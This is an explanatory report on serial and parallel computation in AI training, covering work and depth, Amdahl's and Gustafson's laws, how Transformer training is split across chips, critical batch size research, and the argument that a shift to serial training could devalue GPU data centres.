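# Serial and parallel computation in AI training, and the long-run value of GPUs

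## Serial work, parallel work and the chips that do each

A computation is serial when its steps must run one after another, because each step needs the result of the one before. It is parallel when it can be split into pieces that many processors can handle at the same time. Almost every real program mixes the two, and the mix largely determines which kind of machine runs it well.

Training a modern AI model is mostly parallel work. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. AI companies do this mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that the five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025, and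 that GPUs account for roughly 80% of all revenue from AI chips. The value of these chips depends on there being parallel work for them to do.

### Work and depth

Computer scientists describe a parallel computation with two numbers. The work, W, is the total number of operations. The depth, D, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. If every operation takes one unit of time, W is the running time on a single processor and D is the shortest possible running time with unlimited processors.

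Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A single processor has to do them one after another, but 512 processors can add the numbers in pairs, 256 of them can then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds. The work W is therefore 1,023 and the depth D is 10. Applying a scrambling formula to a number, then to the result, and so on 1,023 times involves the same amount of work, if each use of the formula counts as one operation. But each use needs the result of the one before, so the depth is also 1,023, and 511 of the 512 processors sit idle unless somebody finds a shortcut through the formula.

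For a machine with P processors, Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, bound the running time T from both sides:

max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D

The lower bound holds for any schedule, because P processors can do at most P operations at a time and nothing can shorten the longest chain. The upper bound holds for any schedule in which no processor sits idle while an operation is ready for it. At each step, either all P processors are busy, which can happen at most W/P times before the work runs out, or some are idle. If some are idle, every ready operation is being done, so the longest remaining chain becomes one link shorter, which can happen at most D times. The ratio W/D is therefore roughly the number of processors a computation can use well. It is about 100 for the addition and 1 for the scrambling formula.

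### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The best-known argument against large parallel machines is older than this notation. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in production computing went on managing data, that this share had barely moved in ten years, and that the work looked sequential. Programmers might cut it by half, but hardly by two thirds. On those figures a parallel machine could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one. The paper contains no equations, but its argument fits in one line. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then

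speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/P)

If p is 0.99, a hundred processors make the program about 50 times faster, and a million make it just under 100 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. Running the serial 1% twice as fast would double that limit to 200. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

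Two decades later, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8% on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives such programs a speed-up of between 110 and 200, but Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. The formula assumes a problem of fixed size, whereas the Sandia group had given the bigger machine a bigger problem, as people usually do. Nearly all the additional work was parallel, while loading the program and reading the data took about as long as before. If s is the share of its time that the parallel machine spends on serial work and P is the number of processors, the speed-up over a single processor is s + (1 − s)P, which rises linearly with P. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, shows that the two laws have the same form, because Gustafson's is Amdahl's with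 a parallel fraction that grows with the machine.

The benefit of extra processors then depends largely on what makes the problem larger. Gustafson lists grid resolution and the number of time steps among the settings that simulation users adjust to fill the time they have. A finer grid adds operations that can run in parallel, while more time steps lengthen the serial chain, which extra processors can't shorten. *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a University of Washington course text, names deep learning as a field that has got around Amdahl's law by solving larger problems. This is largely true, though a larger neural network also adds some serial work.

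### One training step of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual design is the Transformer, a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list for the layer above. Training repeats one step many times. In the forward pass, the model takes a batch of texts and computes, layer by layer, a prediction of the next token at every position. The backward pass compares those predictions with the real tokens and works from the top layer down to find the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Chips that handled different parts of the batch then average their gradients. Finally, the optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) uses the average to adjust every weight slightly, and the next step begins with the new weights.

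Much of this can happen at once. The model can process the texts in a batch in parallel because they do not depend on each other. It can also process the positions within a text in parallel because the whole text already exists. It predicts the second token and the thousandth together, using a mask that hides later tokens from each position. Each layer does use information from earlier positions, but only from the layer below, whose results are already computed. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which can also run in parallel because each entry of the result is a separate sum.

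Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, identify two dependencies that remain. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each step needs the weights from the previous step.

The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers and trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. That makes about 350,000 steps in a row, or somewhat more, since the early batches were smaller. Each step runs forward and then backward through all 61 layers, so the run includes over 40 million layer passes that must happen one after another. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations. With 49 billion weights active for each token, the total comes to about 10^25 operations, or more than 2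 × 10^17 per layer pass. One H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, would need nearly two minutes at its theoretical top speed to complete a single layer pass.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer and trained their larger model for 300,000 steps of one second each, on eight GPUs, with about 50,000 tokens in a batch. DeepSeek's run used perhaps a fifth more steps and about five times as many layers (61, up from 12), but its batch was nearly 1,900 times as large. This is an example of Gustafson's reply, but beyond the critical batch size, adding data to each step no longer reduces the number of steps in proportion.

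### Why Transformers displaced recurrent networks

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text token by token and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each position to the next. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, each state requires the one before it, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available. Developers could still process many texts in parallel, but longer texts take up more memory, so fewer fit at once.

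The Transformer replaces the hidden state with attention, which compares all positions with each other directly. Vaswani and colleagues show that the number of sequential operations grows in proportion to the length of the text in a recurrent layer but stays constant in an attention layer. DeepSeek began its run with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and ended with sequences of a million. At that final length, a recurrent layer that computed its states one by one would have needed a million sequential steps in each pass.

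Attention compares every pair of positions, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. For long texts, it does more total work than a recurrent network but in fewer sequential steps, which suits anyone who owns many processors. There were also other reasons to switch to attention. The larger 2017 model beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation by more than two points on BLEU, the standard score, and training it took about an eighth as many operations as training a leading recurrent ensemble. Attention also links distant words directly, while a recurrent network has to carry information through every state in between.

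### Dividing a step among chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of Llama-405B, which has 405 billion weights. Training it takes nearly 13,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights, the gradients, the optimiser's records and the intermediate results. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the developers need more than 160 of them for memory alone.

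There are four main ways to divide the job, and large runs combine them.

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups exchange gradients once per step.
- Tensor parallelism divides the individual matrices. The chips must combine partial results inside every layer, so they need very fast links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which hand their results along the line.
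- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Different chips hold different experts, and tokens travel to the right chip and back.

For long texts, engineers also split the sequence across chips. All this splitting requires chips to communicate and leaves fast chips waiting for slow ones. In models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose experts sit on several machines, communication between the machines can take up to 60% of training time before engineers optimise it.

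Pipeline parallelism is limited by the serial order of the layers. If a whole batch goes through eight stages in one piece, seven stages are idle at any moment. Engineers therefore split the batch into m microbatches that enter the pipeline one after another. With N stages, the idle share falls to (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m), which is 11% for eight stages and 56 microbatches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that eliminates the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage needs yet, but each microbatch still passes through the layers in order. Tensor parallelism can shorten the time that one layer takes, and data parallelism can make room for a larger batch, but neither lets a layer or a training step start before the previous one has finished.

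### Throughput and latency

Throughput is how many operations or tokens a machine completes per second across all its tasks. Latency is how long one step takes. A machine that serves 1,000 people at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 50,000 tokens per second and a latency of 20 milliseconds per token. Another might serve ten people at 1,000 tokens per second each, with a fifth of the throughput and a twentieth of the latency. In the bound on running time, throughput determines the W/P part, and latency determines the other part because a chain of D operations takes D times as long as one.

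GPU designers gave up speed on individual tasks to get high throughput. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to GPU programming explains that a GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic, while an ordinary processor, or CPU, devotes more to storing data nearby and controlling the order of instructions. The design comes from computer graphics, where a chip has to colour millions of independent pixels within a thirtieth of a second and the time taken by any one pixel hardly matters. An NVIDIA GPU runs threads, each a small sequence of instructions, in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. When one group is waiting for data from memory, the chip switches to another. With enough threads, this keeps the chip busy and maintains throughput, even though each wait is as long as before.

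A CPU core is built to finish one thread quickly. It keeps recently used data in large caches, runs instructions out of order when their inputs are ready, and predicts the outcome of each branch so that it can start on the next instructions early. These mechanisms take up silicon and power, which is why a CPU runs tens of threads at a time and a GPU runs thousands. They speed up tasks with many conditional branches, where the next operation depends on the last result. On a GPU, threads in a group share each instruction, and they lose much of that benefit when they take different branches.

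Running a trained language model involves both parallel and serial work. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process all its tokens together. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Patel and Singh describe prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory, because the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new token and, for a single user, uses each weight only once per fetch. The 8-billion-weight version of LLaMA-3 takes up 16 gigabytes, and an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic. Serving many users together raises throughput because they share each fetch of the weights, but no single user gets an answer sooner.

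Wafer-scale chips reduce that delay by keeping the data next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Chipmakers print processors on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, but their machines can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which normally sets the maximum size of a chip. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), Cerebras found a way to run wiring across the boundaries between these areas, so the whole wafer works as one chip. Cerebras's share prospectus (2026) lists the WSE-3 at 46,225 square millimetres, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, readable at 21 petabytes per second. That is a little over half the memory of an H100, read about 6,000 times as fast. A newer system, the CS-4, began shipping in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Cerebras Systems*.

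A wafer-scale chip is still a parallel machine. *MeshRT* (2026), a paper on software for such wafers, describes a grid of cores with no shared memory, in which a message takes longer the farther it travels. The wafer has low latency because distances are short and memory is nearby, but it needs many operations at each step in a computation to keep its cores busy. That suits a neural network with many wide layers. A CPU core is still better for a long chain of single, branching operations, which would leave almost all of the wafer idle.

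## The argument that serial training would strand GPU data centres

A company that fills a data centre with GPUs is betting that the best way to train AI will stay parallel for as long as the chips last. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, posted in August 2024, Gwern Branwen asked what might make that bet fail, using the example of a company that spends $50 billion on GPUs and another $50 billion on everything around them.

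A GPU data centre suits computations that are moderately parallel. SETI@home was an extreme case of parallelism, in which volunteers' home computers searched radio recordings for signs of alien life without needing to exchange data with each other. At the other extreme, every step of a computation depends on the one before. Training a large model lies in between, and it needs a very fast network because the chips exchange results at every step. Gwern guesses that a single run stops gaining from extra chips at around a million GPUs, because of communication delays and Amdahl's law. A new training method could make the work either more or less parallel, and which of these happens matters a lot to anyone who already owns the GPUs.

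### A search regime

In a search regime, training consists mostly of exploring many independent branches, such as attempts at a proof or lines of play in a game, and learning from the results. Gwern's model for this is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games of the program against itself, and only 64 newer ones to train the network on those games. The moves within a game have to be played in order, but thousands of games can run at once.

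A GPU data centre can do this work well, but its owner has paid for more than the work needs, because independent branches don't need a fast network or a single site. Volunteers trained Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, on home computers across the internet. Gwern guesses that a company with all its GPUs in one place would have overpaid by about 20%. Its chips would still be useful, though it might worry that small competitors could pool their machines, or that models might become much more capable as soon as somebody gave them more computing power.

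### A serial regime

In a serial regime, the best training method depends on many steps in sequence and cannot use many chips at once. Gwern takes this possibility seriously because deep learning is unusual. Most important scientific problems are highly serial, on Gwern's account, and for a long time scientific computing neglected GPUs in favour of fast links between processors. Training could turn out to resemble those problems after all. Gwern lists several developments that might bring this about:

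- a second-order optimiser, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and which learns so much from each example that it wins despite spreading poorly over many machines;
- a return to recurrent networks, in a form that cannot process a whole text at once during training;
- training in millions or billions of tiny steps, perhaps on one example each, in place of hundreds of thousands of large ones;
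- a way to find or create the most useful next example, so that adding others to the batch gains little;
- something that nobody yet takes seriously.

Gwern doubts that serial training would bring back the CPU, because that would require a radically different kind of neural network. More likely, the model would still consist of large matrices, and a single copy would learn from one example or a handful at a time. Engineers could divide those matrices among a few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred. Adding more would slow each training step, because exchanging partial results would take more time than sharing the arithmetic saved. In a data centre with a million GPUs, a hundred-GPU run would occupy 0.01% of the chips. The rest could run older models but could not speed up the main run.

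The ideal machine would then be a single chip that takes one model through its forward and backward passes as fast as possible. Gwern considers Cerebras's wafer-scale chip the only good candidate, citing a test in which it solved equations more than 200 times as fast as a cluster of CPUs. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft et al., 2020) describes that test, which used the first Cerebras system. The program solves the equations by improving a guess in repeated rounds. Each round updates about 550 million points, mostly in parallel, but cannot start until the previous round has finished, much like a training step. A round took 28.1 microseconds on the wafer and about 6 milliseconds on some 16,000 CPU cores, a ratio of 214. Gwern gives the cluster's time as about 2 milliseconds, which would make the ratio only 71.

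The test is good evidence that latency can be the main limit on a computation's speed even when each step contains a great deal of parallel work, since more CPU cores would have sped up the cluster little. It is weaker evidence about AI training, because it did not include a GPU. The cluster also calculated with 64-bit numbers and the wafer mostly with 16-bit ones, which favoured the wafer, although the wafer had more than twice as many points to update.

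### Half a year or 25 years

Gwern then supposes that the new method needs half a year on the fastest chip available. That chip completes a forward and backward pass in 1 millisecond, while a B200, one of NVIDIA's GPUs, takes 50. A competitor with only GPUs would need 0.5 × 50 = 25 years for the same run, and buying more GPUs would not shorten it. Whoever owned the fastest chip per step would therefore reach the market years ahead of everyone else. The competitor could look for fast chips of its own, try to make the method parallel at an enormous loss of efficiency, or give up and offer its GPUs cheaply to the leader.

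Half a year at 1 millisecond per step comes to about 16 billion steps, some 45,000 times as many as in the DeepSeek-V4 run. If the new method needed only DeepSeek's 350,000 steps, the fast chip would finish in six minutes and the GPUs in five hours, and nobody would gain a commercial lead. The example therefore requires a method that takes far more steps than today's and cannot use many chips. Training on one example at a time fits that description. A second-order optimiser is meant to need fewer steps, so it would weaken the example unless each step contained a long chain of operations. A recurrent network has such a chain, with one link for every token of the text.

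Nobody would start a 25-year run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that runs of more than 14 or 15 months do worse than runs that start later with better hardware and algorithms. The research group Epoch AI has since put the limit at about nine months, which makes half a year a realistic length for the leader's run. The competitor would do better to wait for algorithms to improve. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they become three times as efficient every year in total computation, though the number of serial steps may not fall as quickly. If it did fall that quickly, the competitor's best plan would be to wait three years and then train for 11 months, finishing almost four years after the leader began. The leader would lose most of its nominal 25-year advantage, but it would still be more than three years ahead and could use the better algorithms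 too.

The 25 years also rest on the assumption that latency limits the whole run. Let s be the share of the leader's time that latency limits, and suppose that GPUs match the fast chip on everything else. A competitor that starts at once then needs

0.5 × (50s + 1 − s) years

Each percentage point of latency-limited time adds about three months. The result also depends heavily on the gap between the chips, as a comparison with a 10-fold gap shows.

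| Share of the leader's time that latency limits | Time on GPUs, 50-fold gap | Time on GPUs, 10-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 12.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 10% | 3 years | 11 months |
| 1% | 9 months | 6.5 months |

With a 50-fold gap, the competitor finishes years after the leader even if only a tenth of the run is latency-limited. Extra GPUs could speed up the parallel part, but the serial tenth alone would take two and a half years. With a 10-fold gap and the same share, the competitor finishes less than six months after the leader.

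Gwern puts the probability of a serial regime below 25%, without giving a date, and thinks an ordinary GPU data centre, perhaps with a shift to search, is a more likely route to human-level AI. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but Gwern thinks it is high enough to justify spending $100 million or more to hedge a $100 billion investment. DeepSeek's 2026 run used very large batches and shows no sign of a move to serial training.

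### A version in which only part of training turns serial

In January 2025 NVIDIA's shares fell by 17%, a loss of roughly $600 billion in market value. Fortune (2025) attributed the fall to the success of DeepSeek. Yuxi Liu, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the usual explanation was poor economics, because cheaper AI could well increase demand for chips. Liu thought Gwern's argument was a better reason to worry about NVIDIA, and applied it to reinforcement learning.

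DeepSeek had just released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model generates complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The model writes each rollout one token at a time, so a longer chain of reasoning is a longer serial computation. A smaller batch means fewer rollouts can run side by side before the model is next updated. Liu pointed out that large AI companies were repeating the R1-Zero experiment with far more computing power. If they found that it worked better with both longer chains and smaller batches, the reinforcement learning phase would suddenly become highly serial. Pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns from existing text, would still need giant GPU clusters.

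Liu's conclusion is milder than Gwern's. NVIDIA would keep its position in GPUs but would have to share its profit margins with a maker of fast serial chips, perhaps Groq, whose chips run trained models at low latency. Profits across the industry would keep growing, but NVIDIA's share price depends largely on expected growth, so a smaller share of those profits would be bad for its investors. A competitor training models without fast serial chips could still fall far behind. If latency limited a tenth of the leader's total training time, the delay would be the same as in the table.

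NVIDIA has since moved to keep some of that margin. It made a $20 billion deal with Groq, as Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. On 1 December 2026 it also announced joint systems in which its GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras wafers handle decode. Both moves concern running models, which is also how rollouts are generated.

Liu also returned to the subject in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), which argues that some problems require many steps in order whatever the training method, and that future progress therefore depends partly on faster sequential hardware. The section "Problems that need many steps in order, and the recurrent models that could solve them" examines that claim.

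### What the argument assumes

Gwern's conclusion assumes that there is a 50-fold gap in speed, that no parallel substitute exists, that a single run decides the market, and that competitors can't get enough fast chips. If any of these assumptions fails, the leader's advantage shrinks and may disappear.

The 50-fold gap is an illustration, not a measurement. Besides the comparison with CPUs, Gwern cites a benchmark in which Cerebras ran a trained language model, Llama-3.1-70B, 20 times as fast as H100 GPUs. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, so training a large one would require several wafers, and Stratechery describes the links between Cerebras's chips as a weak point for training. The measurements in "Chips built to finish one task quickly" are relevant to how large the gap would be.

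Even some methods that look completely serial may have a parallel substitute. *Pipelined Backpropagation at Scale* (Kosson, Chiley and colleagues, 2020) is about training with a batch of one, although Gwern cites it as proof that Cerebras was working on large batches. The method is a form of pipeline parallelism in which single examples follow one another through the layers without a pause. The drawback is that gradients arrive late, after other examples have changed the weights, and the researchers devised two corrections for this. On two standard image datasets, several networks reached the same accuracy as with ordinary training. The researchers simulated the method on GPUs, so their results do not show how fast it would run on a wafer.

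Choosing the best next example could also use many GPUs. They might generate and score thousands of candidates while a few fast chips trained on the best ones. AlphaZero used a similar split, with 5,000 chips generating games and 64 training the network. This method would combine search with serial training, so most of the data centre would still contribute to the main run. The evidence on optimisers and batch sizes is in "How many chips one training run can use, and whether new optimisers would change that", and Liu's conjecture is covered in "Reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning".

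A three-year lead is decisive only if customers have little use for anything but the leader's model. Competitors could keep improving their models by parallel methods, including training on text written by the leader's model. Gwern expects the remaining GPUs to run "low-value old models", but older chips have proved lucrative outside training. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre to serve its customers. According to Stratechery, the site has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, which were originally used for training. Gwern also accepts that a company with a serially trained model could run it on its existing GPUs. The chips might therefore no longer be used for training but still have value. "What a serial shift would do to the price of existing GPUs" discusses how much value they would lose, and "Past changes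 of algorithm and what they did to hardware demand" gives the historical comparison.

Gwern imagines the leader buying up the supply of fast chips and perhaps acquiring Cerebras outright. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that by November 2026 Cerebras had deals with OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Microsoft and a backlog of $26 billion, much of it for OpenAI. A competitor whose chip took twice as long per step as the leader's could still finish Gwern's half-year run in a year. The difficulty would be getting enough of these chips in time, which is the subject of "How a buyer of compute can hedge".

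## How many chips one training run can use, and whether new optimisers would change that

With every training method, extra chips eventually stop speeding up the run. With today's methods, that limit depends mostly on the critical batch size, because a batch of ten million tokens can occupy far more chips at once than a batch of ten thousand. A new method would make training more serial if it lowered the critical batch size, and more parallel if it raised it.

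### Gradient noise

Each training step uses a batch, which is a sample of text, to estimate the true gradient, an average over all the text the model might learn from. When the batch is small, chance differences between examples dominate the estimate, so doubling the batch is about as useful as taking a second step. When the batch is very large, the estimate is already accurate, and doubling the batch barely changes the step.

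In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI worked out roughly where one case turns into the other. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give their formula for the gradient noise scale:

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here |G| is the length of the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. A step with batch size B achieves about 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the improvement that a step along the true gradient would. That fraction is 9% when B is a tenth of B_noise and 91% when B is ten times B_noise, so using a hundred times as much data per step gives only ten times as much progress.

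Over a whole run, this becomes a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps a training run would need with an unlimited batch size, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with an unlimited number of steps. McCandlish's critical batch size is E_min/S_min.

| Batch size, relative to the critical batch size | Steps, relative to S_min | Examples, relative to E_min |
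|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

S_min is the minimum number of sequential steps needed to train the model. Multiplying it by the number of layer passes in each step gives the minimum number of layer passes that must run one after another, which adding chips cannot reduce.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, fitted the trade-off to language models of several sizes at Cerebras and found that it matched real runs well except at very small batches. The noise formula is less reliable. It assumes that the optimiser moves the weights directly against the gradient and that the error surface curves equally in every direction. Language models usually train with Adam, which adjusts the size of the change separately for each weight. Merrill and colleagues computed the noise scale for two open models, with 1 billion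 and 7 billion weights, and found it to be several orders of magnitude below the batch sizes that those models could use efficiently. The dependable way to find the critical batch size is to train at several batch sizes and compare the results.

### Growth with data

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, did this for five models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They first trained each model in batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each, on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. The loss the model reached (its average error in predicting the next token) became the target. They then counted the steps the same model needed to reach that loss with batches of up to 16,384 sequences. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than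 it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. This test is stricter than McCandlish's and corresponds to the second row of the table, where the batch is a fifth of his critical batch size.

By this measure the critical batch size rose from about 380,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. The larger models had also trained on more data, so Zhang and colleagues varied model size and data separately. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, a model ten times as large could use a batch only about 20% larger. The critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the data when they kept the model the same. Both results have plausible explanations. Beyond a certain width, networks that see the same data learn in nearly the same way at every step, so making them wider does not change how much noise they can tolerate. More data produces a better model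 with subtler remaining errors, and it takes more examples to detect how to correct them.

The fit is B* ≈ 22.9 × D^0.47, where D is the training data in millions of tokens and B* is the batch size in sequences of 512 tokens. A caption in the paper gives D in billions, but the forecasts below it match the formula only if D is in millions. For a run on a trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 7.5 million tokens and 130,000 steps. For ten trillion, it gives about 22 million tokens and 450,000 steps. Ten times as much data therefore requires three to four times as many sequential steps, even though larger batches absorb much of the growth in data.

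The minimum number of steps, S_min, also grows. Its fitted value tripled from about 1,300 for the model with 85 million weights to about 3,900 for the model with 1.2 billion weights, while the data grew 14-fold. The original small-batch run of the larger model took 187,500 steps.

These are long extrapolations. The largest runs in the fit used about 25 billion tokens, and ten trillion is 400 times that. At a trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' curve for 50% overhead already gives a smaller batch than their 20% curve, which is impossible because a looser limit must allow a larger batch. For the 33 trillion tokens of the DeepSeek-V4 run, the 20% formula gives a batch of 38 million tokens and about 860,000 steps. DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens and took about 350,000 steps. Either the company accepted some wasted data in return for a shorter run, or its model could use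 larger batches than the formula predicts.

Bergsma and colleagues also found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data, not the size of the model. They conclude that a company in a hurry can train a smaller model on more data than usual. The smaller model makes each step quicker, and the larger batch lets more chips take part. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had warned that such runs would suffer more from latency because they take more steps. That is true if the batch size stays the same, but a larger batch cancels part of the increase in steps.

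### Raising the batch during a run

The critical batch size also changes during a training run. Merrill and colleagues measured it on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took copies of a model saved at different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the others. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens.

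A fixed batch size is therefore too large at the beginning or too small later on. The researchers trained the 1-billion-weight OLMo on 608 billion tokens, starting at about 4 million tokens per batch and doubling the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Including a final phase on 50 billion more tokens, the run took about 89,000 steps, 43% fewer than the 157,000 taken with a fixed small batch, and its final loss was slightly lower. A third run used the largest batch from the beginning, took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run, and finished with a loss only 0.002 higher. However, on a set of standard tests, the small-batch model gave the highest probability to the correct answers and the large-batch model gave the lowest, so saving steps may make the model slightly worse in a way that the training loss does not show.

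The levelling-off could be a problem for very long runs, because if the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, the number of steps after that grows in proportion to the data rather than its square root. DeepSeek's much larger batches suggest that this ceiling is not universal, but the levelling-off still makes the square-root rule less certain.

Newer work has changed the theory without changing this picture much. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, report that McCandlish's theory fails for a newer training schedule, in which the size of the weight changes stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. They too recommend changing the batch size as the run proceeds. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula for the final loss with separate terms for the number of weights N, the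 batch size M in tokens and the number of steps K:

loss = L₀ + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

Schaipp fitted the constants to 246 published training results. With these constants, the batch that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data D is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. That is 4 million tokens and 240,000 steps for a trillion tokens of data, and 15 million tokens and 660,000 steps for ten trillion. These are optimal batches rather than critical ones, so a company could use somewhat larger ones, because batches within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5% of the computation. The formula also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' finding that batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size.

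As Schaipp points out, the fit is obviously wrong to put L₀ at about zero, because that would mean a large enough model could predict text without error. On a second set of runs, the constants for model size were quite different, though the best batch size grew similarly with data.

A smaller experiment suggests that Zhang and colleagues' formula may underestimate the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs on 10.4 billion tokens. The best losses at the different batch sizes were within 0.004 of each other, although the number of steps fell from about 40,000 to 5,000 as the batches grew. For that much data, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of only 0.9 million tokens.

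### The latency wall

A training run must last at least as long as its number of steps multiplied by the minimum time per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this constraint to work out how large a run could be.

They simplify the Transformer to a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each. A training step has to do these in order, forward and then backward, so each layer needs four multiplications in sequence. On NVIDIA's A100 GPU, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and passing results between chips takes about as long, so they allow 9 microseconds per multiplication. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, however many GPUs share the work.

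About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the run could process about 9 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train a model with 440 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight. That training would take about 2 × 10^31 operations. This limit is the latency wall, and a company could not exceed it by buying more of the same chips.

Training becomes inefficient much sooner, because moving data within and between chips starts to take longer than the arithmetic. In simulations of H100 GPUs, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when training runs reached about 2 × 10^28 operations. A three-month run of that size would need about 2.5 million H100s working at their theoretical top 16-bit speed. Gwern's guess that one run stops benefiting from more GPUs at around a million is therefore the right order of magnitude.

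When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their estimates in 2024, the largest run had used about 10^26 operations, and the record was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 2 × 10^27 by the end of 2026, which is a tenth of the efficient limit and a ten-thousandth of the wall. DeepSeek's run used about 10^25 operations, far below both.

The wall is only a rough estimate, because errors in the assumptions are squared:

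largest run ∝ (batch size × length of run / (number of layers × latency))²

A nine-month run, which is about the longest that is sensible, would allow nine times as much computation as a three-month run. Cutting every latency to a tenth would allow a hundred times as much computation. Wider models with fewer layers would also help. Zhang and colleagues found that adding width had the same effect on the critical batch size as adding depth.

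The largest uncertainty is how fast batches can grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size rises as the sixth root of a run's total computation, but DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its best batch sizes rose as about the cube root. If the critical batch size also rises as the cube root, the limit on efficient training moves from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 operations. Cost would then limit runs long before parallelism did, since even 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

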